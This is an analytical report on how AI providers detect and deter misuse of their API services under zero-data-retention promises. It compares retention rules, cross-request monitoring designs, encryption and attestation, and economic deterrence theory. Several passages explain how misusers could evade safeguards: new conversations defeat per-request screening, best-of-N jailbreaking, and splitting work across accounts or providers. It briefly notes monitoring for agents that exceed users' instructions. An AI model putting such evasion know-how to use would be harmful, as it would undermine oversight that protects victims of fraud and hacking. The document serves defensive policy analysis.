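# Deterring misuse of AI services when providers can see little of customers' data

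## What providers promise not to see, and who might misuse that

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run large AI models on their own computers and sell access to them, directly or through a cloud company. These providers forbid some uses, such as hacking and fraud, and enforce these rules by checking what customers send. Many business customers do not want copies of their data on someone else's machines, and providers have promised some of them that no copy will remain. How well a provider can deter misuse under such a promise depends partly on engineering and partly on economics.

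A bank's programmers might use a model to check and rewrite its payment software. Because the code is confidential, the bank's contract bars the provider from keeping the code or the model's answers. If a programmer left the bank's access key in a file that outsiders can open, a thief could copy it and ask the same model for help breaking into other companies' networks. Those requests would come through the bank's account, so the bank would pay for them and the promise of confidentiality would cover them too.

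The bank is invented, but such a theft is plausible. In *Artificial authentication*, a guide to abuse of Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, Graeber writes that attackers actively seek access to companies' AI systems through compromised keys.

### What a provider ordinarily stores

A prompt is whatever the customer sends to the model, such as a question, often with documents or code attached. In a business, the sender is often a program that uses an API (application programming interface), a fixed format for sending requests from one computer to another and getting answers back. Each request carries an access key, a long secret string that identifies the account. Anyone who has the key can use the account, so Anthropic has warned developers never to expose keys in a web page's code. The usage policy is the provider's list of forbidden uses. A classifier is an automated system that scores a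 prompt, an answer or a series of them for signs that someone is breaking that policy.

By default, most providers run classifiers and store some recent traffic. OpenAI keeps "abuse monitoring logs", which may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs, for up to 30 days, or longer if required by law or to protect someone from harm. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, the Gemini API's retention window (the period for which a provider keeps prompts and answers for safety checks) is 55 days. Automated systems scan the traffic, and authorised employees may read what the scan flags. Google's possible responses range from an email, through temporary limits and suspension, to closing the account.

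Other providers store less. According to the September 2025 version of Google Cloud's *Abuse monitoring*, the company logged a customer's prompts only after classifiers detected suspicious activity. Google Cloud now keeps its logs for up to 90 days and exempts customers who have signed a master agreement, presumably the larger ones. Microsoft, which hosts OpenAI's models on its own cloud, may sample a customer's prompts and answers once its algorithms detect signs of abuse. AI models review the sample first, then employees if necessary. Amazon's cloud division, AWS, uses classifiers to check traffic to the models on its Bedrock service, without human review. But it retains content for certain models, and says some model makers require human review by Amazon as a condition of access.

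The store matters because it allows cross-request monitoring, which means checking many requests together, over time or across accounts. Per-request screening checks each prompt and answer separately. If the thief asks for a network scanner on Monday and a password-guessing script on Thursday, each request could have come from someone testing the bank's own defences. A provider that kept no record of Monday's request can't compare it with Thursday's.

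### Four promises, of which ZDR is one

Under zero data retention (ZDR), as Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it, the company keeps no prompt or response "at rest", meaning saved to storage, once it has returned the answer. The data still passes through the provider's machines while the model works on it. Customers of both OpenAI and Anthropic must apply for ZDR and be approved, and Anthropic approves each organisation separately.

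People often confuse this promise with three others: that no employee will read the data, that the provider will not train models on it, and that no automated system will scan it.

A provider's promise not to read customers' data mostly follows from its promise not to store it, since staff cannot read data that no longer exists. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also states explicitly that customer content is not available to the company's personnel for review. However, a provider can store data that its staff cannot open, and OpenAI's newer monitoring design depends on this.

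ZDR adds almost nothing to the protection customers already have against providers training on their data. Since March 2023, OpenAI has not trained on data from its API unless the customer opts in, whether or not the customer has ZDR. Microsoft makes the same commitment, as does Google in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. A bank that only wants to keep its code out of the next model therefore does not need ZDR.

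Providers offering ZDR do not promise to stop scanning. OpenAI says its safety systems still evaluate each interaction individually under ZDR. Microsoft distinguishes most clearly between what stops and what continues. For customers it has approved for "modified abuse monitoring", it turns off storage and human review, but automated review may continue as prompts come in. If automated review finds severe or recurring abuse, Microsoft may limit the customer's access or ask the customer to let it resume human review. Microsoft also acknowledges that detection "may be less accurate" without human review.

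ZDR can even lead to more automated intervention. OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* covers the models that the company rates as most capable at hacking. Customers using these models can temporarily lose access if suspicious activity passes a threshold. For ZDR customers, OpenAI may also refuse individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. A likely reason is that the provider cannot review these requests later, so it has to judge them immediately.

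### Where "zero" stops

The largest of ZDR's several exceptions is for flagged traffic. If Anthropic's automated systems flag a chat or session, Anthropic may keep its inputs and outputs for up to two years, even under ZDR. So if a classifier catches the thief once, the evidence from that session can survive, though no text remains from the requests it missed. OpenAI lists no such standing exception for text, but it reserves the right, after written notice, to withdraw ZDR from a particular customer for particular models where it needs to investigate or prevent "severe risk activity". It may then store and read what its classifiers flag.

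The promise also depends on which features and models a customer uses. Anthropic keeps batch jobs (large sets of requests that a customer submits together) for 29 days, and uploaded files until the customer deletes them or they expire. It does not block these features for ZDR customers, so a bank can use them and have its data retained without much noticing, while a careful misuser avoids them. Anthropic has also required 30 days of retention for its strongest models since June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*. Bonifacic (2026) reported in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* that the company loosened this rule in November by letting enterprise customers keep prompts and responses on their own servers.

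OpenAI scans images and files for child sexual abuse material when customers submit them. If its classifier detects a potential case, OpenAI keeps the image for manual review, even if the customer has ZDR. AWS reserves a similar right to store, review and report flagged images on Bedrock, according to *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

OpenAI gives the law as its reason. The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* (2022), section 2258A of title 18, requires a provider that obtains "actual knowledge" of an apparent offence to report it to the CyberTipline of the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but does not require providers to monitor users or to "affirmatively search, screen, or scan" for evidence of one. A company that chooses to scan and confirms what it has found, however, has that knowledge and must report it. The U.S. Congress' *Revising Existing Procedures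 On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024) lengthened the period for which providers must preserve reported material from 90 days to a year. It also raised the maximum fine for a first knowing failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for providers with at least 100 million monthly users, and to $600,000 for smaller ones.

This exception is compatible with ZDR because a single image can be the whole offence. OpenAI's *Build with child safety in mind* explains the usual technique, perceptual hash matching. Software computes a digital fingerprint of an image that survives resizing and compression, then compares it with fingerprints of known abuse material. Other classifiers look for abuse images that nobody has catalogued yet. Neither method needs a record of the user's earlier activity. A fraud campaign spread over two hundred innocent-looking emails has no comparable fingerprint, and section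 2258A does not require a provider to report it.

### What the provider can still see

A provider that deletes every prompt still holds a fair amount of information about the account. OpenAI has a separate category, "system data", which includes account information, usage statistics, billing records and support requests. A provider can also see when each request arrives and from what network address. Under zero data retention (ZDR), Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, but not the text they classified.

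In the bank's case, these traces might be enough to reveal a stolen key. Requests at three in the morning from a country where the bank has no office, or a bill that doubles in a week, suggest that somebody new is using the key. The provider still can't tell from them what that person wants, and a thief who keeps the volume low and rents a server in the bank's own city will barely change the usual pattern.

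Classifier scores preserve a little information about prompts that weren't kept, because repeated high scores indicate what kind of activity is going on. Providers act on these patterns. When an organisation's requests repeatedly score high for dangerous biology or chemistry, OpenAI first returns an error and emails a warning. If the requests continue past a set period, usually seven days, it cuts off the organisation's access to the model. Providers can do this without keeping the prompts, but only if the classifier recognises the individual requests.

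The customer can see far more than the provider, because it can log its own prompts in full and gets tools for monitoring its staff. OpenAI's *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* lists audit logs and a dashboard that breaks down API usage by product, team or project. Whether this visibility helps depends on who is misusing the service.

### Five kinds of misuser

Of the possible misusers, a thief with stolen credentials is the one the bank has the strongest incentive to stop, by searching its logs and canceling the key. The bank is paying for the thief's traffic and could lose its own access because of it. But if the provider penalizes the misuse by suspending the account, the bank bears the loss and the thief looks for another key.

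A rogue employee uses the employer's legitimate access for a forbidden purpose. For example, a programmer at the bank might use it to run a fraud on the side. Here too the employer wants the misuse to stop, and it can punish in ways that a provider cannot, since it knows the person's name and can dismiss them or call the police. But it may be less willing to tell the provider, because admitting the misuse could put the whole bank's access at risk.

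Now suppose the bank builds the model into a chat assistant for its account holders, and one of them uses it to write scam letters. This misuser is an end user of a customer's product, perhaps one of millions, and has no contract with the provider. The customer wants to avoid a scandal, but policing users costs money and the misuser may be a paying one. To give customers more reason to police their users, OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance. It also encourages developers to send a "safety identifier" with each request, a scrambled code that stands for one end user without naming them. The identifier lets OpenAI suspend only the user it suspects of hacking, when it might otherwise suspend the customer's entire organisation.

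The customer can also be the offender, either as a front company or as a real firm that sells spyware. Nobody inside the account then opposes the misuse, so only the provider, the victims and the state are left to act against it. The customer is the only party with a full record of the prompts, which would normally help it monitor for misuse, but here it has the most reason to hide that record. The approval process for zero data retention (ZDR) offers some protection, though a well-prepared front company may get through it.

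The operator of many false accounts also has no insider who might object. The operator spreads the work so that no single account looks bad, and accepts that some will be lost. Providers approve ZDR organisation by organisation, so these accounts are probably mostly under ordinary monitoring, where a provider can compare their prompts. The operator can also hide among the end users of someone else's product. OpenAI warns developers that blocking an identifier only works if they stop the blocked user from opening a new account, and under ZDR that task falls largely to a customer who may never have met the user.

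### Three levers

A provider can use three levers against all five. It can raise the detection probability, which is the chance that it notices a given act or campaign of misuse and traces it to an account. It can raise the penalty, which includes everything a detected misuser stands to lose, from the account to damages or prosecution. And it can review samples of traffic, chosen at random or flagged by a classifier. ZDR lowers the detection probability, at least for misuse that shows only across many requests, and it rules out most review unless the customer agrees to open its records. In theory it doesn't affect the penalty, so the obvious idea is to make up for rare detection with heavier penalties.

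Economists have studied that exchange for decades in models of audits and fines, and researchers have observed how real taxpayers and offenders respond when the odds of detection or the penalty change. The evidence for AI services is newer and less complete. It includes measurements of how much misuse classifiers catch and how often they flag legitimate use, providers' own reports of the misuse they have found, and observations of how customers and misusers behave when monitoring tightens.

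## Providers' documents: three ways to monitor with limited access

Suppose the thief who copied the bank's key asks for a network scanner on Monday and, in a new conversation on Thursday, for a password-guessing script. OpenAI and Anthropic have published descriptions of three designs for handling such requests. In one, the provider checks each request and then deletes it. In another, the provider keeps everything on its own machines for a month. In the newest, the customer keeps the record, and the provider's software reads it where it is stored.

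### Check the request, then delete it

Under ZDR, Monday's request reaches the provider over an encrypted connection, and the provider's computers decrypt it because the model cannot process encrypted text. A classifier scores the prompt, the model writes an answer, and a classifier may score that too. If the scores are low, the provider returns the answer and keeps neither the prompt nor the answer. Anthropic does keep the classifier's result, so after Monday's request the bank's account may have a low score attached to it but no record of what the thief asked for.

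Providers keep some data derived from the text for a short time after a request ends. They cache the model's intermediate calculations for a long prompt so that they don't have to repeat them when another request begins with the same text. OpenAI may keep these calculations, encrypted, for up to 24 hours on the machines that run the model. Anthropic holds them in memory for a set period and then deletes them. Neither company describes using this cache to look for misuse.

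Even if the classifier checks only one request, that request normally contains the whole conversation so far. Models do not retain earlier requests, so the customer's program resends the conversation each time the user adds a line. If the thief moved from network maps to password guessing within one conversation, the last request would contain both. Anthropic has a feature that avoids this resending by holding the conversation in memory for up to an hour. For ZDR customers, its API blocks some requests that use the feature, and the documentation tells them to send the full conversation instead.

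A user can defeat the check by opening a new conversation. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic's Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats OpenAI's own example from Axios, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software and, in a later conversation, about remote access or what security tools can detect.

### Keep everything for 30 days

Anthropic decided that checking and deleting was not enough for its strongest models, so it adopted a 30-day rule for what it calls Covered Models. Anthropic's *Covered Models* lists six, from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to the 5.2 versions of November. Each Fable model shares its underlying model with the Mythos of the same number but has extra safeguards, especially for hacking and biology. Anthropic makes the Fable models generally available and offers the Mythos models only to approved partners.

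A bank with ZDR cannot enter this arrangement by accident. If its software calls Fable 5 from an account set to zero retention, the API returns an error. An administrator has to switch on retention for a particular workspace, a subdivision of the account with its own settings. The bank's other workspaces keep ZDR. The bank can therefore keep its payment code out of the 30-day store, but for that code it has to use models that Anthropic does not class as covered.

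Now suppose the thief sends Monday's request to Fable. The classifiers score it as before, but Anthropic stores a copy. When Thursday's request arrives, Anthropic's software can analyze it together with Monday's and everything else the account has sent that month. It could detect, for instance, that an account previously used only to rewrite payment software is suddenly sending requests about other companies' networks.

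If the software flags the account, a person may review the stored conversations. Anthropic says that none of its staff can read them by default. Only a small set of approved reviewers can get access, through a controlled path, and every access is recorded in a log that they cannot suppress or alter. Anthropic gives flagged content as an example of what permits review, so there may be other grounds. It deletes the data automatically after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it. Eligible customers can add their own encryption keys and a further set of access logs.

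Anthropic justifies the rule by citing two kinds of attack. One is "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one gets through. The other is a long campaign, such as state espionage or data theft for extortion. The long campaign seems the better argument for storing text. Hundreds of near-misses should leave a run of high classifier scores even under ZDR, but a campaign of requests that each score low does not.

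When Anthropic announced the customer-held alternative, it also argued that stolen credentials are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Billing records and network addresses can reveal a careless thief, as the bank's case showed, so the text is most useful for detecting thieves who are more careful.

Customers resisted the rule, and Anthropic has partly suspended it while it builds that alternative. For now, eligible organisations can use the Fable models under ZDR for internal business applications. For these customers, the thief's first request is again gone by the time the second arrives. Anthropic says that its real-time classifiers and enforcement systems still cover all traffic, and that it may withdraw the arrangement, including in response to misuse. The limit to internal applications would generally exclude something like the bank's chat assistant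 for account holders, although Anthropic lets certain products built on Claude extend the option to their own business customers.

### Have the customer keep the record

OpenAI previewed its customer-held design, Private Safety Processing, on 19 August 2026. It began rolling the system out to API customers on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, an article by the AI consultancy Convective. Anthropic's plan for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards became public the day after OpenAI's preview, according to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that Anthropic's system entered public beta in November.

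The two companies describe much the same threat. OpenAI writes about people who repeatedly probe its safeguards, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Both systems also monitor for AI agents that go beyond their users' instructions. The companies differ in how they reached the design. OpenAI presents its system as a way to keep offering ZDR when some other deployments required retention that many organisations could not accept. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compared the two policies on the day of the preview.

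Anthropic already required customers to let it retain data and was looking for a way to soften that requirement. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company consulted more than 100 customers, including every US bank that regulators class as globally important to the financial system. Some objections were about paperwork, because a company that lets a new supplier hold sensitive data has to notify its own customers and amend contracts. Others were about access. Privileged legal papers, non-public information and drug-safety reports have tight rules on who can see them, and these customers wanted any human reviewer to be one of their own trained staff.

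#### Private Safety Processing

Convective's article summarises OpenAI's implementation guide and gives the fullest account of what happens to a request. The model answers Monday's prompt as usual. If a safety classifier flags the interaction for further checking, or a sampling policy selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the bank's own storage on Amazon's S3 service or Microsoft's Azure. The record expires after 30 days, and the bank must not set its storage to delete it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and the record's location, but no copy of the record. The index presumably also lets OpenAI's software detect a missing record, which would be useful if the customer were the one misusing the service.

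Automated systems then look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, OpenAI receives the activity's category and severity and uses them to decide whether to act against the account, without its staff reading what the thief wrote. The bank receives the full alert and can investigate it with the information in its own systems. If the bank thinks the alarm is false, it can appeal. It may choose to give up some confidentiality by sending OpenAI the relevant text, and it may need to do so to have its explanation believed.

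Under the sampling policy, even a request that looks harmless can be recorded. OpenAI's public documentation confirms sampling for a related product, Private Retention with Private Safety Processing, in which OpenAI stores the records and may keep "flagged content and a sample of requests" for automated review. Convective is the source for the version in which customers store the records. The two versions probably select requests the same way, since they belong to the same system.

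How much sampling helps depends on the rate. Suppose the policy kept one unflagged request in a hundred, each chosen independently. If neither of the thief's two requests triggered a classifier, the chance that both were recorded would be 1 in 10,000. A campaign of 200 such requests would leave two records on average, and at least two about 60 per cent of the time. Two requests out of 200 may not be enough to recognise a campaign. If the policy sampled whole accounts instead, the provider would have no record of most campaigns but a complete record of the few it caught.

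Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", gives OpenAI a middle step between ZDR and reading a customer's data. After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a specific customer without changing the rules for others. It then stores that customer's content in encrypted logs on its own infrastructure, and no person reviews them unless the law requires it. OpenAI's staff may read what the classifiers flag only under a further measure reserved for severe risks.

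#### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

Anthropic's system gives customers three options, which they can choose separately: storing data in their own cloud account, using their own encryption keys, and having all review automated. A customer that chooses only the keys still has its data on Anthropic's machines, so one cannot tell from the product's name alone who holds the data and the keys.

Suppose the bank takes all three. Monday's request passes the real-time classifiers and the model answers it. Anthropic's system then sends the text to the bank's storage as "Sealed Safety Data", the API documentation's term. Anthropic's software analyses a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, including attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons and signs of stolen or leaked credentials. The window appears to include all the traffic, as the 30-day rule does, whereas OpenAI's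 system stores a selection. If so, the software could compare both of the thief's requests, even if each looked innocent alone.

When the software finds a pattern, it creates a file called a "Safety Case". The file contains no prompts or responses, according to *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026). The bank's security team can fetch it from storage or through an API, and can feed it into the system that collects the bank's other security alerts. The team would then look up the conversations, see that no employee had written them, and cancel the key.

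The new arrangement also closes part of the gap that batch jobs and uploaded files leave in ordinary ZDR. Under Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with ZDR, the API rejects new batches and Anthropic's hosted service for running agents does not start sessions, but uploaded files remain a gap. Anthropic charges nothing for the safeguards, but the bank pays its cloud company for storage and for moving data in and out.

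The table compares the versions of the two systems in which the customer holds the records.

| | OpenAI: Private Safety Processing | Anthropic: Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| What triggers a record | A classifier refers the interaction, or a sampling policy selects it | Apparently any use of a covered model |
| Where the record lies | The customer's Amazon S3 or Azure storage; OpenAI keeps an index | The customer's Amazon S3 or Google Cloud storage; Microsoft's cloud to follow |
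| Who holds the keys | The customer can add its own key, and OpenAI's key alone then cannot decrypt the record | The customer, if it takes that option |
| How long it lasts | 30 days | 30 days, going by the rule for covered models |
| What the provider learns | Category and severity of an alert | Probably the results of real-time classifiers; Anthropic's announcement does not settle whether it also gets the cross-request flags |
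| What the customer learns | The full alert, which it can check against its own records | A Safety Case without prompts or responses, which it can check against its own records |
| Who can act | The customer and OpenAI | The customer, on any flag; Anthropic, at least on what its real-time classifiers find |

In August, after OpenAI's preview, the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia of Greyhound Research said Anthropic and OpenAI disagreed about evidence, according to CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). He said Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case file and the vendor to hold the alert. Anthropic has since left the case file with the customer too, and it may no longer hold the alert either.

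### What reaches Anthropic

Anthropic wrote in its announcement that flags "go directly to the customer and their people take it from there". It did not say whether it also receives a copy of the flags or a count of them. Pogorelec describes two ways a Safety Case reaches the customer, through the customer's storage and through an API.

Anthropic does have other information. Under its older ZDR agreements, it keeps classifier results to enforce its usage policy, and it applies its enforcement systems to customers using Fable under the temporary ZDR arrangement. It would be surprising if it exempted customers of the new system from either, so Anthropic can probably suspend an account whose individual requests score high. It is much less clear whether it can act on a pattern that only the cross-request monitor finds. Doing so would be technically easy, since Anthropic's own software finds the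 pattern in most deployments, but in the announcement Anthropic neither commits to acting on such patterns nor reserves the right to.

It is also unclear whether Anthropic keeps flagged text under the new system. According to its API documentation, the two-year rule for flagged sessions applies "regardless of arrangement". But Pogorelec, citing Anthropic, writes that neither the company nor its cloud partners keep copies once the text has moved to the customer's storage, and that none of their staff can review it. Both statements could be true if Anthropic keeps a copy before the transfer when a real-time classifier flags text, which would give it some evidence of its own against a dishonest customer. Or the two-year rule may not apply to the new system, which would leave Anthropic almost no such evidence.

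This matters much more when the customer is a front company than when a thief has stolen a bank's key, because the bank wants to know about the theft and can stop it. If only the front company receives the flag, the offender learns that its campaign has been detected, and nobody else does. OpenAI's design avoids that outcome, but OpenAI would see only a category and a severity, so it would have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer without seeing what the customer did. Even an honest customer may not act on every alert, a problem economists have studied in other settings.

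### When a cloud company runs the checks

Many businesses reach these models through a cloud company they already use, and that company may then do the monitoring. The product names are easy to confuse. Anthropic handles the customer's data on "Claude Platform on AWS", while AWS handles it on Amazon Bedrock. Google sells one version of Claude that Anthropic manages and another that Google manages. Pogorelec reports that for Bedrock and the Google-managed version, the cloud company operates Enterprise Frontier Safeguards and the whole flow of data stays in its environment.

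AWS's rules on Bedrock depend on which company made the model. For most OpenAI models, AWS keeps only traffic flagged by classifiers, for up to 30 days, and eligible customers can ask for full zero data retention (ZDR). For Claude Fable 5 and 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what the classifiers flag. Customers eligible for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have ZDR on these Claude models until 31 December 2026, after which AWS will keep all their traffic too. AWS plans to let these customers use their own keys and storage. In each case, an automated system checks the stored traffic "offline", some time after the customer has received the answer.

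AWS does not share the stored prompts and answers with the model's maker. If the thief had stolen a Bedrock key, Anthropic's investigators would not see the requests under any of the three designs, so AWS would have to act. It can email the account holder to ask about the use, and suspend access if the customer breaks the rules or fails to reply, though a front company could reply.

This division suits a customer that already trusts AWS with everything else, but it also gives a misuser another way to split the work. Someone who sends one request through Anthropic and a later one through Bedrock leaves one record with each company, and on the terms AWS describes, Anthropic could not put the two texts together. The customer-held designs have a similar problem. Both OpenAI and Anthropic cite coordination across accounts as a reason for monitoring, but records from different customers are now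 kept in different stores under different keys. Software could in principle read several stores and compare them, or compare summaries, but neither company explained in its announcement whether its software does so.

### What encryption and attestation can prove

Both companies assure customers that company employees cannot read the records in these systems. DeepLearning.AI's *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* points out that this assurance leaves much unanswered. The provider's own software still has to decrypt and read the data to scan it, wherever it is stored. The bank will want to know which program can do that and what prevents a person from doing the same.

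Encryption is only a partial solution. OpenAI's existing key-management service uses the usual arrangement, in which OpenAI generates a data key to encrypt the content, and the customer's own key service holds a master key that encrypts the data key. The customer gives OpenAI limited permissions on that key service. When OpenAI's software needs to read something, it sends the key service a request to unlock the data key, and the customer can record the request or withdraw the permission. Someone who copied the stored data could not read it, but any software with permission can, and the key service cannot control what that software does with the text afterwards. Withdrawing permission would also stop the monitor from reading the text, so a provider would presumably treat that as grounds for cutting off the customer's access.

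Confidential computing is meant to limit who can use the permission. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* defines it as a set of technologies that protect data in use as well as in storage and in transit. The central component is a trusted execution environment, an isolated part of a computer that keeps its memory encrypted and decrypts data only when a computation needs it. Even someone who has taken over the machine's operating system should not be able to look inside.

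Remote attestation lets an outsider check which program is running in the environment. The processor computes a fingerprint of the loaded program and signs that fingerprint with a key built into the chip. The outsider verifies the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one they expected. Meta's white paper *Private Processing for WhatsApp* describes a comparable system that relies on this check to show that the correct code is running and that nobody has altered it.

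The next step is to release decryption keys only after attestation succeeds. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system that sends a key to the protected environment on this condition. Its example protects a model maker's model from the company whose machines it runs on, but a bank could use the same method to protect its records. The bank's key service would release the key to the approved monitoring program inside a protected environment, but not to an engineer at the provider who requested it from a laptop.

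With this in place, the bank would have evidence of which program reads its records, instead of only the provider's word. But a fingerprint identifies a program and doesn't show what it does. If the approved monitor contained a line that sent whole prompts back to the provider, attestation would still confirm that the approved program was running. Somebody has to read the code, and read it again whenever it changes. Providers will want to change their detectors often, because misusers change their methods. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's work on privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates among the unsolved challenges of such systems, along with appeals, incidents and where to draw the boundary of trust.

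A guarantee about the monitor also doesn't cover the machines that answer the request, which handle the prompt first and could copy it. To extend the guarantee to those machines, the provider would have to run the model itself in protected hardware. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* is about that larger task, protecting both the customer's data and the provider's model. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* points out that even then the customer has to trust the company that made the chip, the operators of the network, and the abuse-monitoring system itself.

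Outside experts can do some of the checking. Google commissioned the security firm NCC Group to examine Private AI Compute, Google's system for processing personal data in protected hardware. Ten consultants spent a total of 100 person-days examining the overall architecture, the encrypted channels, the safety modules and other parts (NCC Group, 2025). The scope excluded the AMD-based confidential-computing platform, so even a review of this size left part of the hardware unchecked.

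OpenAI did not mention confidential computing or attestation when it previewed Private Safety Processing, nor did Anthropic when it announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Gogia thought OpenAI's architecture was entirely feasible and that the hard part would be verifying it. When DeepLearning.AI compared the two plans, before either system was generally available, neither company had published an independent audit. OpenAI has since published a technical white paper.

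A customer can learn from such documents where its records are supposed to go and who is supposed to be able to open them. The documents are much less useful for estimating the probability of detection. The two announcements describe systems the companies were still building, and give no figures for how many spread-out campaigns the software catches or how often it mistakes a bank's own security testing for an attack.

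## Theory: can heavy penalties make up for rare detection?

How often a monitor must catch misuse to deter it depends on how much the misuser stands to gain and how much they would lose if caught. The best-known implication of the standard economic analysis is that rare detection can be enough if the penalty is heavy.

### Becker's condition

In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) treated crime as an ordinary economic choice. In his account, people offend when they expect to gain more from crime than from spending the same time and resources on something else.

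Suppose an offence brings a gain g, the chance of detection is p and the penalty is f. The offender collects g either way and loses f with probability p, so the average result is g − pf. A risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average, offends if g is larger than pf and holds back if it is smaller. If the thief expects to make $2,000 from the bank's stolen key and the chance of detection is 10 per cent, the penalty has to exceed $20,000 to deter the thief. If the chance is 1 per cent, it has to exceed $200,000.

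Since only the product of p and f matters to such a person, an enforcer can halve the chance of detection, double the penalty and deter as much as before. Detection takes police time or, in a provider's case, computing, reviewers' salaries and the goodwill of customers who dislike scrutiny. A fine costs society almost nothing, because somebody else receives what the offender pays. Becker concluded that if offenders are risk-neutral, the loss to society is smallest when the probability of detection is close to zero and the penalty is high enough to make up for it.

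The calculation is simpler when the enforcer cannot change the chance of detection, which is roughly a provider's position under ZDR. In their encyclopaedia entry *law, public enforcement of*, Polinsky and Shavell (2008) trace the rule for this case to Jeremy Bentham in 1789. The fine should equal the harm divided by the probability of detection. An act that does $5,000 of harm and has a 5 per cent chance of detection would therefore carry a fine of $100,000.

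However, Becker's p is the probability of conviction, which is lower than the probability that somebody notices. A provider can close an account on its own judgment, but to win damages or help a prosecutor it has to convince a court, and it has little evidence if it has deleted the prompts. So although ZDR does not change the penalties in the contract or the criminal code, it probably makes the heaviest ones harder to impose. Customer-held records would help when the customer is the victim, since the customer could give them to the police, but they would hardly help when the customer is the culprit.

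Severe penalties can also make punishment less likely. Becker noted that judges and juries may be unwilling to convict when the conviction carries a harsh penalty. OpenAI's staff might hesitate in the same way before cutting off a bank's access if they had not seen its prompts.

### Penalties that misusers cannot pay

A fine works only if the offender can pay it. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, pointed out that someone with $30,000 in assets will treat a liability of $100,000 like one of $30,000. Once a fine exceeds the offender's assets, raising it further adds no deterrence, and only a higher chance of detection deters more. The $200,000 penalty would therefore work on the thief only if a court could reach that much of the thief's money. An unidentified thief in another country may have no assets a court can reach.

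One remedy is to put the liability on somebody who can pay. Polinsky and Shavell recommend fining an employer for whatever part of the penalty its employee cannot afford. The same reasoning supports OpenAI's decision to make ZDR customers responsible for their users' compliance, since it gives the bank a reason to supervise its staff and protect its keys. Such liability does little against a front company, which can own almost nothing. A provider could ask for a deposit before granting ZDR. In *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance*, Shavell (2004) found that rules of this kind can improve behaviour but may shut out some parties with few assets. Here, those parties would include small, honest firms.

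Even when misusers can pay, the heaviest penalty is wrong for small offences. Stigler (1974, first published 1970) observed in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* that a thief who would lose a hand for taking five dollars might as well take $5,000. If a provider permanently banned everyone who broke any rule, a user who had already asked for a scam letter would face no extra penalty for asking for ransomware. A difference between the two penalties discourages people from moving up to the worse offence, an effect economists call marginal deterrence.

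A provider can preserve that difference by keeping penalties for minor breaches low, though some people will then find minor breaches worth committing. It can also look harder for the worst offences. In Polinsky and Shavell's example, police can discourage kidnappers from killing their victims by putting more effort into catching those who do. Providers already do some of both. Google uses graduated responses, and OpenAI has a special procedure for dangerous biology and chemistry.

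### Paying to stay hidden

In Becker's model, offenders take the chance of detection as given. In practice, they try to lower it by wearing gloves, shredding documents and opening foreign bank accounts. Sanchirico's *Detection Avoidance* (2006) argued that the theory of law enforcement had largely ignored these efforts. An exception was Malik's *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* (1990), which showed that the highest possible fine is not necessarily the best one when offenders can spend money on avoiding detection.

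A heavier penalty makes offending less attractive, but it also gives anyone who offends anyway more reason to hide it. In Sanchirico's example, lowering the chance of detection by one percentage point is worth $1,000 to an offender facing a $100,000 fine and $2,000 to one facing a $200,000 fine.

Hiding takes effort and money, which deters offending a little by itself. But a rational offender hides only when the benefit outweighs that burden, so on balance hiding weakens deterrence. The easier it is to hide, the more deterrence weakens. A misuser may only have to open a new conversation to evade per-request screening, but evading cross-request monitoring requires slowing down, disguising the whole pattern or splitting the work across accounts.

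Punishing concealment does not discourage it much. Sanchirico argues that it gives offenders a reason to hide less, but also to get better at the hiding they still do. He thinks enforcers do better to reduce how much concealment offenders get for their money. By this standard, a contract clause that forbids splitting up requests would probably achieve little. Cross-request monitoring could be valuable even if it caught few campaigns, because it would make the others slower and more expensive.

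Tabbach argues in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance* that Malik's conclusion holds only under limited conditions. Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, found that the maximum fine is still efficient if offenders' efforts to hide respond more to how often the authorities punish than to how severely. In the same model, a tougher policy can lead to fewer arrests and more crime. So if a provider bans fewer accounts after raising its penalties, it can't tell from that number alone whether misuse has fallen or is better hidden.

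### Wrongful punishment and attitudes to risk

Innocent customers can also lose their accounts, which weakens deterrence because it makes good behaviour less safe. Polinsky and Shavell's version assumes that the innocent are as likely as the guilty to be investigated. Suppose the investigator wrongly clears a guilty person with probability a and wrongly punishes an innocent one with probability b. A guilty person then expects to lose (1 − a)pf and an innocent one bpf, so offending adds only (1 − a − b)pf to the expected loss.

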